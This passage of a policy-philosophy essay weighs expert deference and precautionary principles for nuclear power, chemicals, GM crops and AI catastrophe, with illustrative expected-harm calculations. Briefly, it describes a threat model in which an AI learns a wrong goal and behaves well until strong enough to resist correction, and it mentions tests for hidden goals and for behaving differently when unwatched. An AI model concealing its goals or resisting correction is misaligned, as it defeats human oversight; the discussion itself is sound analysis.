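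Disagreement among experts does show that nobody has established that AI is safe. AI Impacts thinks its survey disproves the comforting belief that nobody who works on AI is worried, though it doesn't treat the numbers as reliable forecasts. It also points out that a government can't avoid guessing, because letting development continue is as much a bet on the future as slowing it. Citizens can therefore follow Anderson's advice to suspend judgement when deciding what to believe, but a government can't use it to decide what to do. Whether very high stakes could make up for the lack of agreement is a separate question.

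### Which overrides the principle allows

The four conditions give different results for the four hazards:

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | GM food | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | High: engineers and radiation scientists study reactors directly | Varies, because some chemicals have had little study | High on food safety | Partial: few people know both the technology and the arguments about catastrophe well |
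| Agreement | High on normal operation, lower on severe accidents | Low where the evidence comes mainly from animals | High | Low: recent medians range from 2% to 25% |
| Feedback | Good on normal operation, but only a few severe accidents | Slow, because diseases appear late and have many causes | Fairly good: people have eaten it for about 30 years | None on catastrophe, some on misbehaviour |
| Freedom from interest | Mixed: industry employs many experts, but radiation bodies keep a model it dislikes | Poor: experts' views vary with their employer | Mixed: companies profit, but publicly funded research agrees | Poor: companies, campaigners and specialists all have a stake |

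The principle lets officials override the public on nuclear power, within limits. They can rely on experts who say that a reactor in normal operation does little harm, even if most people disagree. But they can't rely on experts in the same way for a precise probability of disaster, because experts have had few chances to check such an estimate. Officials can treat approved GM crops as safe to eat, but they have to judge chemicals case by case.

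AI experts' estimates of extinction risk do not justify overriding the public, because the experts disagree with one another by a factor of more than a hundred and none of them has had any feedback on the question. A government could still tell people that many informed researchers think a catastrophe is possible, since that is true whoever is right. It could also prepare for smaller disasters before the public asks, because experts and superforecasters agree that one is likely.

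By the same reasoning, officials shouldn't dismiss the public's fears about AI. A minister who told voters that experts had shown there was nothing to worry about would be claiming a consensus that doesn't exist. Someone who accepts this principle can consistently say that governments should follow the experts on reactors and GM food but not on AI, but they can't cite the experts as proof that AI is safe.

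The principle would also have given much less support to nuclear experts in 1975. They had little experience of accidents, and their main study came from an agency that promoted reactors. Reviewers soon found that it understated its uncertainty. People who opposed nuclear power then had better reasons not to defer than people who oppose it now. The experts earned much of their authority later, from decades of operation and a few serious accidents. AI-risk specialists couldn't earn theirs this way if they are right about extinction, because nobody would survive to learn from the accident. If they want governments to act on their estimates, they need a justification that doesn't depend on their track record.

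## Catastrophic stakes and precaution

People who can't cite a track record can still cite what might be lost. The world can recover from even a very bad reactor accident, but not from extinction. If the size and permanence of the possible loss determine how cautious a government should be, one rule could support both licensing nuclear power and restraining AI. Yudkowsky and Soares made this argument briefly when they said that AI's developers were gambling with the whole species. The rule seems neutral between overruling public fear and overruling public complacency, because a loss is just as large whether people dread it or ignore it.

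### Reactors, coal and AI in one calculation

Expected harm allows us to compare these dangers on one scale. The numbers below are illustrative, and some are little more than guesses.

Coal causes nearly 25 deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh) of electricity, according to Olano, in *Chart*. This counts air pollution and accidents but not climate change. Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) takes its fossil-fuel figures from a study published in 2007, so they may not fit today's power stations. Suppose that reactors cause 0.03 deaths per TWh, a common estimate that includes Chernobyl and Fukushima, and that they produce 2,700 TWh a year worldwide, roughly their current output. Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would kill five billion people. That is the least that counts as a global catastrophe for Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to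 Prevent Catastrophes?*

| Over ten years | Calculation | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running the reactors | 27,000 TWh × 0.03 | 810 |
| Replace them all with coal | 27,000 TWh × 25 | 675,000 |
| AI catastrophe, 10% chance | 0.1 × 5 billion | 500 million |
| AI catastrophe, 1% chance | 0.01 × 5 billion | 50 million |
| AI catastrophe, 0.01% chance | 0.0001 × 5 billion | 500,000 |
| AI catastrophe, 1 in 10 million | 0.0000001 × 5 billion | 500 |

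Reactors are so much safer than coal that the exact figures hardly matter. Even if the nuclear estimate were a hundred times too low, running the reactors would cause 81,000 deaths, about an eighth of what coal would cause. What replaces the reactors matters much more. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* describes nuclear power and renewables as far safer than fossil fuels, and choosing between them as less important than giving up fossil fuels. If wind and solar could replace the reactors, closing them would cause few or no deaths, and the decision would depend on money, reliability and the chance of a rare disaster.

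The expected deaths from AI exceed those from replacing every reactor with coal if the chance of catastrophe is above about 1 in 7,400. But this doesn't show that governments should restrict AI. We compared running reactors with the alternative, and we have to do the same for AI, which means asking what a restriction would cost and how much of the risk it would remove. Suppose that restricting AI for ten years would cost 10 million lives, mostly because new medicines would arrive later, and would remove half the risk. The verdict flips where the lives lost equal the lives saved:

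- Break-even probability = lives lost by restricting ÷ (deaths in a catastrophe × share of risk removed)
- 10 million ÷ (5 billion × 0.5) = 0.004, or 0.4%

The restriction saves lives on average if the risk is above 0.4% per decade and loses them if it is below. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% over a century comes to about 1% a decade if the risk is constant, so on these assumptions Ord should favour the restriction. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave 0.12% by 2100, or about 0.016% a decade, so they should oppose it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes much higher figures, such as Yoshua Bengio's 20%, which would easily support the restriction.

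The break-even point is no firmer than the guesses behind it:

| Lives lost by restricting AI | If it removes half the risk | If it removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.004% | 0.02% |
| 10 million | 0.4% | 2% |
| 100 million | 4% | 20% |

The highest figure is 5,000 times the lowest. About 600 million people die in a decade, so the figure in the bottom row is based on AI preventing a sixth of all deaths without the restriction. That is very optimistic, but some company heads have promised something similar. Two people who agree that the risk is 3% can therefore disagree about a restriction because they expect different things from AI, or from the restriction.

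A restriction may do little to reduce the risk if other countries don't adopt it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states competing to build superintelligence and assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state pauses only if it thinks it would lose more in a catastrophe than it could gain from the race. If neither state thinks so, both keep racing because each fears the other will win, even if they know the race could ruin them both. But if the leading state fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, it may pause on its own.

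Pausing AI development can also increase risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in which each extra month of safety research makes later development safer but leaves the world exposed to other hazards in the meantime. In one example, a twelve-month pause cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, but the same pause could raise it if the research were less productive or the exposure greater. A restriction that increases the overall risk has no break-even probability, because it would do harm however likely a catastrophe was.

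### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

Many people think governments should guard against a catastrophe without first working out its probability. This idea is usually called the precautionary principle, although the name covers a family of rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sums them up as "better safe than sorry" and gives asbestos as an example of the harm they are meant to prevent. By the time scientists had established that asbestos caused lung disease, it was often too late to avoid severe harm.

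The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. It says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions require precaution whether or not it is cost-effective. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* attributes one of these to Aven, who holds that when the conditions are met, people should either take precautions or not carry out the activity.

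In *Laws of Fear*, Sunstein objected that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including precaution. A government that keeps its reactors risks a meltdown. If it closes them and burns coal, smoke will kill people and the climate will warm. If it closes them and burns nothing, hospitals may lose power. The principle seems to give clear advice only because people think about one danger at a time. AI poses the same problem. A country that builds it may lose control of it, but a country that bans it may go without cures or see a hostile rival build it first.

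Critics therefore say that the precautionary principle is either trivial or incoherent. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls this the dilemma objection. Critics consider the weak version trivial because no reasonable person waits for complete certainty before taking precautions.

But people do argue as if uncertainty were a reason to wait. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes opponents of AI regulation who cite scientific uncertainty as a reason to ignore calls for it, and argues that the precautionary principle could in theory require regulation even where scientists disagree about whether a threat exists. The weak version at least rules out the argument that governments should do nothing about AI because experts disagree. It doesn't determine how much they should do, and anyone who thinks scientists still disagree about GM crops could apply it to them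 just as well.

One proposed repair for the strong version is to require a minimum amount of evidence before it applies. Steel replies that the principle would still be incoherent, because if there is enough evidence that a ban would also do serious harm, it recommends both for and against the ban. Another proposal is to consider only the most salient danger in a given context. In Per Sandin's example, a surgeon prescribes antibiotics to prevent an infection, and this counts as a precaution against infection even though overuse breeds resistant bacteria. Steel rejects this too, because a sensible hospital would take resistance into account. Someone who considers what AI might do but not what a ban might do is making the mistake Sunstein described.

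### Sunstein's rules for catastrophic and irreversible harm

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) still supported taking precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible, for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians delay when the costs of a precaution come immediately and its benefits come much later. Sometimes nobody knows the probabilities, so nobody can calculate the expected harm.

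The first two reasons support using expected harm carefully. They resemble Wiener's account of why people neglect rare disasters, and they would lead a government to spend more on guarding against a catastrophe than voters asked for. The third is more radical, because it suggests that governments should sometimes choose the option with the least bad worst case, regardless of how likely that case is. Philosophers call this the maximin rule.

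Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate ethics, limits the rule to cases where nothing is known about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent the catastrophe, it costs very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. A ban on advanced AI fails at least two of these conditions, because it might not hold and could be very expensive. Steel points out that almost any sensible rule would recommend a cheap precaution that was sure to work, so Gardiner's conditions leave out the hard cases.

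In a companion article from the same year, Sunstein proposed a separate rule for irreversible harm. Governments should be willing to pay something to keep their options open until they know more. Suppose a technology would bring benefits worth 100 if it turned out to be safe, and would do permanent damage worth 1,000 if it did not, and there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous. Waiting five years would reveal which it is, but would cost 20 of the benefits:

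- Go ahead now: (0.95 × 100) − (0.05 × 1,000) = 45
- Wait, then go ahead only if it is safe: 0.95 × (100 − 20) = 76

Waiting is better even though going ahead would be worthwhile on average. But this works only if people learn something while they wait. If the government waited five years, learned nothing and went ahead anyway, the result would be 26, which is worse than not waiting:

- Wait, learn nothing and go ahead: (0.95 × 80) − (0.05 × 1,000) = 26

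A company that holds off on building an AI system can still build it later, but nobody can recall a system once people have copied it all over the world. This supports a pause on AI more than a permanent ban, and only if researchers can use the time to find out whether more powerful systems would be safe.

Irreversibility alone doesn't distinguish AI from the other technologies. Some nuclear waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, and a gene that has spread into wild plants may be impossible to remove. Delay also does permanent harm when people die waiting for a treatment. To justify stricter rules for AI than for reactors, someone has to show that the permanent loss from AI would be much bigger or much more likely.

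### Steel's requirements

Steel answers the dilemma by arguing that a precaution should be proportional to the threat, which he breaks down into two requirements. The first, consistency, is that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. The second, efficiency, is that governments should prefer the cheaper of the precautions that meet the first requirement.

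Each version of the precautionary principle specifies how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what to do about it. One version that Steel favours calls for phasing out or significantly restricting an activity if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which it can lead to a catastrophe (quoted in Boyer, 2019, *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*).

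If a large meltdown counts as a catastrophe, the rule requires a government to phase out or restrict its reactors. But climate change also counts, so the government can't replace them with coal without breaking the rule. It could replace them with wind and solar, or keep them and make them safer, and would have to choose whichever cost less. The rule therefore doesn't clearly support either side of the nuclear debate, but it does forbid closing working reactors and burning more coal, as some countries have done.

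The rule also limits what AI-risk specialists can ask for. Yudkowsky has said that nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of nuclear war to stop large AI training runs. Running that risk could plausibly lead to a catastrophe too, so the version of the rule that justifies stopping the training runs also rules out the threat of war. Steel makes a similar point about the 2003 invasion of Iraq, arguing that precaution can't justify a pre-emptive war if no version of the principle consistently supports it. Safety tests, or a pause that researchers use well, would be much easier to justify.

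Yudkowsky could reply that the rule should apply only to extinction, because some people would probably survive a nuclear war. That version might permit the threat. But then the conclusion depends on how much harm triggers the rule. Neil Manson, reviewing Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, complains that Steel never makes clear what counts as a catastrophe. Steel calls climate change catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severely, but he doesn't apply the term to a carbon tax that would reduce world output by 1% to 3.5%. Most people would probably agree, but Manson wants to know how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. A government would have to make that comparison before it could apply the rule to a ban on AI.

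Steel defends precaution on historical grounds, arguing that governments have often waited too long to deal with serious environmental problems and have rarely rushed into regulations that did serious harm, so they should lean towards acting sooner. Boyer accepts the argument but notes that the evidence covers only health and the environment, while Steel applies the principle more widely. Extending it to AI would require some reason to expect the same pattern there. Nuclear power may also be an exception to the pattern, if fear of reactors led countries to burn coal instead. Deaths from coal smoke are easy to overlook, because nobody can say which of the people who died from breathing it would have lived if a particular reactor had been built.

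### Taleb's rule against ruin

The best-known attempt to say when precaution should override everything else leads to a conclusion that most experts reject. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is fine for most risks but not for ruin, meaning a total loss that can't be undone, like that of a gambler who loses everything and can't return to the table. They argue that supporters of an activity that might cause ruin on a global scale must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

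They give two reasons for treating ruin differently. One is that small risks add up. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin once will probably be fine, but not someone who keeps taking it:

- After 10,000 times: 1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63% chance of ruin
- After 50,000 times: 1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 99.3%

The other is that ruin is permanent, so they count its harm as infinite. Multiplying an infinite harm by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh.

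Taleb and colleagues care most about whether harm can spread. They think a reactor accident is local and well studied, so a government can weigh the costs and benefits of a small amount of nuclear power. They would apply the strict rule to nuclear power in large quantities, but they don't say how large. GM crops, by contrast, "fall squarely under" it. They argue that engineered plants can spread and breed with wild ones, and that almost everyone eats food made from them. Traditional plant breeders made small local changes over many generations, and bad varieties died out before they could do much harm. Engineers make bigger changes and spread them across the world in a few years. Taleb and colleagues are not persuaded by the argument that GM crops would reduce hunger, and compare using them for that purpose to playing Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They also think there are safer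 ways to supply vitamin A than Golden Rice.

Taleb's rule would presumably apply to AI as well, because people design AI from the top down, it has no long record, and copies can spread around the world in minutes. A specialist could therefore use the rule to support restraining AI while permitting some reactors, as long as they also accepted strict limits on GM crops. The laureates who defended Golden Rice would have to reject the rule. Anyone who wants to restrain AI because of the risk of ruin, but wants the public to accept GM food, has to explain why GM crops don't pose the same kind of risk.

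### Replies about GM crops

The Parrott Lab, a plant research group at the University of Georgia, objects that genes have no known way to move between plants on the scale a global disaster would require. No plant species grows everywhere, because each is adapted to particular temperatures, day lengths and soils, and changing that would take far more than a few genes. Most plant diseases are limited in the same way, so a single disease is unlikely to wipe out a crop worldwide. If genetic engineering could create a plant that grew everywhere, conventional breeding presumably could too.

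In *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, a letter to Nature Biotechnology, Tagliabue (2015) argues that GM crops don't belong in one category. For decades, breeders have used radiation and chemicals to create random mutations, and people eat the results without special testing. One kind of maize tolerates a weedkiller because engineers inserted a gene, and another because breeders caused mutations in it. Taleb's rule would prohibit the first and allow the second. Oil from engineered canola is also chemically the same as oil from ordinary canola, so it is hard to see how one could threaten humanity if the other doesn't.

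This seems right about the crops that people grow now. Engineered canola has escaped onto roadsides in North Dakota, but it has not taken over the countryside. Tagliabue's point could also make some modified organisms look more dangerous. Scientists have designed gene drives, which push a gene through a wild population of insects even if it harms them. If each product has its own risks, a regulator could approve Golden Rice and still be very cautious about a gene drive. (Tagliabue is less fair about nuclear power. He writes as if Taleb and colleagues had called a nuclear holocaust local, when they were discussing power stations.)

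Taleb and colleagues think biologists have no special expertise in the risk of ruin. They compare asking a geneticist about it to asking a carpenter for the odds at roulette because the wheel is made of wood. Gelman (2015), a statistician generally sympathetic to Taleb's perspective, liked this point. But the odds at roulette depend on how many pockets the wheel has, and someone has to look at the wheel to find out. Similarly, whether a modified gene can spread around the world depends on facts about plants that can't be derived from probability theory. Taleb and colleagues themselves rely on an answer to that question when they call the harm from GM crops systemic.

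Taleb and colleagues could still say that the Parrott Lab's estimate of the odds of ruin, "almost zero", isn't zero, and that an infinite harm makes even those odds unacceptable. But Steven Novella replied in The NESS (2014), a sceptics' website, that banning GM crops would mean relying more on other technologies that may be riskier. If there is any chance that a ban could lead to famine, war and the collapse of civilisation, both options have an infinite expected harm, and the rule can't rank them. Taleb and colleagues would do better to say that governments should make ruin as unlikely as possible. But then they would have to estimate how likely it is with and without the crops, which they had hoped to avoid.

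Their argument about repetition also has a gap, because ruin becomes certain only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough. If the first gamble carried a risk of 1 in 10,000 and people learned enough from each gamble to halve the risk of the next, the total risk would never exceed 2 in 10,000, however long they went on. The argument is strongest against a technology whose risk stays the same or grows with each gamble, which is what AI-risk specialists expect of ever more powerful systems.

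### Which catastrophes count

Opponents of reactors and GM crops also described catastrophes. If describing a vivid disaster were enough to trigger the precautionary rule, anyone could trigger it, and governments would follow whoever told the most frightening story. Defenders of reactors can't answer their opponents just by citing the low death toll from accidents, because some opponents feared that civilian reactors would help more countries build nuclear weapons.

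The numbers from the worked comparison show how much this matters. Replacing reactors with coal would cost about 674,000 extra lives over ten years. Shulman and Thornley assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill at least five billion people:

- 674,000 ÷ 5 billion ≈ 0.0135 percentage points

If civilian reactors raised the chance of such a war by more than this over ten years, coal would be the safer choice, leaving climate change aside. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5% over a century, or roughly 0.5% per decade, so reactors would only have to account for a little under 3% of that risk. They may well account for less, since most of the danger comes from weapons the United States and Russia already have, which closing power stations would not remove. But a 3% share isn't absurd, and anyone who takes a 1% risk from AI seriously can't simply ignore it.

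A rule about catastrophe therefore needs a test for which scenarios to take seriously. One possible test is whether something physical limits the damage. A power station contains only so much radioactive material, and most of it would fall within a few hundred miles. Soil and climate limit where a crop can grow. Nobody has identified a comparable limit on what an AI system more capable than people could do. The test also suggests that physicists did not need to stop using the Large Hadron Collider. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them, and there is no similar evidence that AI is safe.

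Another test is Steel's requirement of a plausible mechanism. Nobody can say how genes from GM crops would spread far enough to cause a global disaster, so that mechanism is missing a step. In the mechanism Shulman and Thornley give for AI, developers train a system by rewarding it for certain outputs, but it may learn a different goal from the one they wanted. In one experiment, researchers trained a system to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game. When they moved the coin, the system kept going right. A much more capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to resist correction. Researchers have observed systems learning the wrong goal, but it is still a prediction that AI systems would defeat any human response.

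But this test is easy to pass, because a clever person can think of a mechanism for almost any disaster. Nuclear war passes, since it is well known how the bombs work, and a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes can provide the plutonium, as a research reactor from Canada did for India's first nuclear test in 1974.

It may be better to ask what evidence could count against a scenario. We can test the prediction that GM food will make people ill against decades of health records. Taleb and colleagues largely reject this kind of evidence. They argue that surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe, and that changes to a whole system need a very long history before the absence of harm means anything. They are right that a few safe years prove little about a rare disaster. But a rule that gives thirty years of evidence almost no weight will forbid nearly anything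 new that spreads.

AI-risk specialists face a similar problem. If they treat bad behaviour by an AI system as evidence that it is dangerous, and good behaviour as evidence that it may be hiding its goals, no behaviour can reassure them. They can avoid this by saying in advance which test results would. For instance, researchers could give a system a hidden goal and see whether their methods reliably detect it, or test whether systems behave the same way when they have no sign that anyone is watching. If good results would lower a specialist's estimate of the risk, then evidence can test that estimate, at least in part.

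| Scenario | Physical limit on the damage | Mechanism | Evidence that could count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor meltdown | Yes | Well understood | Decades of operation |
| Reactors lead to nuclear war | Only the size of the arsenals | Well understood, though rare | Which countries with reactors built weapons |
| GM crops ruin the food supply | Yes, soil and climate | A step is missing | Decades of planting and eating |
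| AI takes control | None known | Partly observed | Tests for hidden goals, but not for the final step |

The tests give specialists a reason to worry more about AI than about today's GM crops, and that reason would make sense to someone with no view on either. The tests also distinguish AI from a reactor accident, but not from a nuclear war that reactors helped to bring about. To distinguish AI from such a war, specialists have to argue about probabilities.

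### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Any rule based on stakes has a problem when a harm is enormous but extremely unlikely. Suppose a stranger threatens to kill 100 billion billion people on other planets unless you hand over your wallet. If you think there is one chance in a trillion that the threat is real, the expected harm is 100 million deaths. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Nearly everyone would keep the wallet, which suggests that something is wrong with multiplying very small probabilities by very large harms.

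One solution is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million, but someone could then get a dangerous project approved by dividing it into small steps that each fall below the threshold. A thousand steps, each with a 1 in 2 million chance of disaster, add up to a chance of about 1 in 2,000. To prevent this, the threshold would have to apply to the whole project, and people would argue about where the project began and ended.

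Most arguments about AI differ from the stranger's threat, which gets all its force from a number of victims that the stranger can increase at will. Deaths from AI can't exceed the world's population unless we count people not yet born, and even the sceptics' probability of 0.12% is 1,200 times a threshold of one in a million.

A sceptic who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten million could fairly say that the specialists were relying on the size of the harm alone, but would need to know a lot to justify a number that small. People can say that a particular flight has less than a one in a million chance of crashing because they have observed millions of flights. Nobody has that kind of evidence about AI, so neither sceptics nor specialists can settle the argument just by naming a number.

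The problem returns if we count future generations. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, the break-even probability in the worked comparison would fall from 0.4% to 0.002%, and it would fall further if we assumed a longer future. The comparison would then favor precaution almost regardless of how much it burdened people alive today.

### The ordinary case for spending more

Shulman and Thornley think governments should not rely on this argument. Longtermists, who are particularly concerned with humanity's long-term future, have often used it to support more spending on preventing catastrophes. But it would also justify demanding extreme sacrifices from the present generation for a tiny reduction in risk. For example, governments might have to cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, and voters would not accept this.

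They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only the interests of people in the usual way, already supports much more spending. They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over ten years on measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and assume that this would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Five billion deaths would be at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points:

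- American lives saved on average: 0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500
- Value at $7 million each: about $1.27 trillion
- Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years: about $646 billion

The estimate uses cautious figures for the value of a life and the discount rate. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, so the package would be worth its cost even if future generations didn't matter.

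The weakest part is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a thousand worlds like ours and saying the package would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. This makes the claim clearer but isn't evidence for it. The package would fail the test if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points (0.1 × 400 ÷ 646).

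Most of the money would also go toward pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. On the same assumptions, spending that much on AI would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000. If a strict limit on AI development cost the United States $5 trillion over the decade, it would have to reduce the risk by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly three-quarters of the 1% per decade that Ord's estimate implies.

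High stakes can therefore justify cheap precautions, but not expensive ones, even for someone who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely. Cheap precautions also override the public the least. A government that funded safety research for this reason would correct people's neglect of a rare danger while keeping their values, much as Sunstein recommends. But citizens who accepted the same estimate of the risk could still refuse to give up $5 trillion.

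## Permitting a risk and restricting an activity

Citizens who refuse to give up $5 trillion are objecting to a restriction, while a town that refuses a reactor is objecting to a danger. A government that licenses the reactor anyway exposes residents to a risk they have rejected. A government that bans a new AI system stops people from building or using it because of a danger they may not believe in. If one of these actions wrongs people more than the other, it needs a stronger justification. Officials could then consistently overrule the public on only one of the two technologies, even if they were equally sure of the facts about both.

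This principle is neutral between people who are too frightened and people who are too calm, as long as it depends only on what the government does to them. But permitting something doesn't always expose people to a danger they can't avoid. Shoppers can choose not to buy labelled GM food, whereas a reactor's neighbours would have to move house to avoid the risk. Approving GM food therefore needs less justification than licensing a reactor, even for someone who thinks the two are equally risky.

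### False positives and false negatives

Restricting a harmless activity is a false positive, and permitting a dangerous one is a false negative. Without better evidence, a regulator can usually reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other.

Scientists mostly guard against false positives. By convention, they don't report an effect if chance alone would produce results as striking as theirs more than 5% of the time. This keeps many mistakes out of the textbooks, but it can also hide large dangers. Suppose a chemical gives tumours to 2% of rats that would otherwise have none, and researchers feed it to 50 rats:

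- Chance that no rat develops a tumour: 0.98^50 ≈ 36%

More than a third of such experiments would find nothing. Yet if the chemical affected people in the same way, it would cause 20,000 cancers for every million people exposed.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson concludes, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk, that officials shouldn't always wait for the proof that scientists require. Inconclusive tests may leave a reasonable suspicion that a substance is harmful, and a government can act on that suspicion before scientists accept it as knowledge. How much suspicion is enough depends on what each error would cost. If restricting a harmless chemical would cost $10 million and permitting a dangerous one would cost $990 million, a restriction is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 1%:

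- 10 ÷ (10 + 990) = 0.01

This calculation leaves out who is harmed by each mistake. A company might lose the $10 million, while the $990 million might stand for the deaths of people who had nothing to do with the chemical.

### Protecting the public before producers

In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette thinks this difference should decide uncertain cases. She argues that if the government wrongly rejects a safe technology, its producers mainly lose money, but if it wrongly accepts a dangerous one, members of the public may lose their lives. When nobody can tell which mistake the government is about to make, she thinks it should protect the public unless the producer can show why it shouldn't. She allows that strong evidence or large benefits can outweigh this presumption.

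A company might ask for its product to be presumed safe, just as criminal courts presume defendants innocent. Shrader-Frechette replies that courts favour defendants because a defendant has the most to lose and is weaker than the state. With a risky technology, the public is the weaker party. Residents usually know less than the company, and someone with cancer can rarely prove what caused it.

They may also struggle to get officials to listen. In 1973 someone accidentally mixed PBB, a toxic flame retardant, into cattle feed in Michigan. There was strong evidence of contamination by September, but according to Shrader-Frechette, local newspapers printed no detailed articles for another two years because officials kept telling reporters that the farmers were wrong. Meanwhile, nine million people ate contaminated meat.

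She is also suspicious of experts who tell the public to accept more risk. A government can defend seat belt laws as an attempt to protect people, but it can't use that defence when it tells people they are protecting themselves too much and then exposes them to a danger for somebody else's profit. In 1987 the EPA proposed limits on emissions from the coke ovens that supply steel mills. Analysts working for the industry objected that even one extra cancer for every 1,000 residents would not justify the cost. Shrader-Frechette notes that the government typically regulated risks above one in a million, so the analysts were defending a risk a thousand times as large. The one-in-1,000 figure was the EPA's upper estimate for the people most exposed, and the true number may have been much lower, but the analysts said the regulation was unjustified even if the figure was right.

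Her argument is weaker where false positives also harm the public. If a town refuses a reactor and the power company burns coal instead, other people breathe the smoke. According to a National Academies report, leaning towards caution protects people only under certain assumptions, such as that removing one hazard will not create significant new ones.

One of Shrader-Frechette's own examples shows how hard that is to know. US scientists established in 1973 that the fungicide EDB caused cancer, but the government took more than a decade to limit it in food. Producers then switched to methyl bromide, an unregulated close chemical relative that she thought was almost certainly carcinogenic too. The International Agency for Research on Cancer later found too little evidence to say whether it was. But methyl bromide turned out to damage the ozone layer, so countries phased out most uses of it.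 Officials trying to put the public first would have had good reason to distrust the substitute, but they would probably have been looking for a cancer risk rather than ozone damage.

### When imposing a risk needs consent

Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions. Expected harm leaves this out. Compare a plan that gives one person a 90% chance of being killed with a plan that gives each of 100 people a 1% chance:

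- One person: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 expected deaths
- A hundred people: 100 × 0.01 = 1 expected death

The first plan has the lower expected harm, but most people would think it much less fair.

If the right had no exceptions, any resident could stop everyone else from driving through town. Hansson thinks exposing someone to a risk can still be acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each gains from being able to drive. The government doesn't need to ask every individual for permission, but it does need to be able to show each of them what they gain.

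This strengthens the case of people who live near reactors. They use the electricity, but so do people 200 miles away who bear almost none of the risk. Officials who want to overrule the neighbours would therefore have to do more than show that few deaths are expected. They might offer cheaper power, a say in how the plant operates, or full compensation for any accident. Shrader-Frechette objects that US law limits how much the victims of a nuclear accident can recover, and that no payment can compensate the dead. The residents of Vernon, New Jersey, had a stronger complaint about the quarry, because they would have got the radioactive soil and apparently nothing in return.

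Whether a reactor is a large imposition depends partly on how dangerous it is. Shrader-Frechette cites government estimates that an accident could kill 150,000 people and that there was a 1 in 4 chance of a core melting somewhere in the United States during the reactors' thirty-year lifetime. No US power reactor has melted down since she wrote. But that estimate implies a 3 in 4 chance of no meltdown in that period, so the record is only weak evidence that she was too pessimistic.

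Both philosophers' arguments favour caution about AI. If the specialists are right, a few companies are exposing everyone in the world to a risk of death, including people who have never used their products and have no say in what they build. Nobody can move away from the danger. But anyone who makes this argument about AI has to accept it for other technologies too. The neighbours of a reactor or a chemical plant never agreed to the risk either, and under Shrader-Frechette's presumption the companies would have to justify it to them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore can't rest their case on consent alone, because the bystanders in their example of London's coal smoke, from If Anyone Builds It, hadn't consented either.

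Applying Hansson's rule still requires estimating how likely a catastrophe is. If AI had a one in a billion chance of killing everyone, it would resemble driving, a small danger that people accept in exchange for large benefits. If the chance were 10%, it would be hard to say the arrangement works to everyone's advantage. A sceptic can therefore accept Hansson's view of consent and still deny that AI companies are imposing a serious risk.

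### Restrictions that people can reasonably reject

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put the burden of proof on the government that wants to restrict an activity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". A forecaster doesn't have to explain a guess about a horse race, but a government that stops someone from releasing a computer program owes that person a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a guess about extinction is a good enough reason.

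They describe three ways to support a probability. An insurer works from past cases, such as the accidents of similar drivers. An astronomer can combine a record of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate how often large ones will happen. Neither method works for extinction caused by AI, because nothing like it has happened and nobody has a reliable theory of it. That leaves the third way, personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

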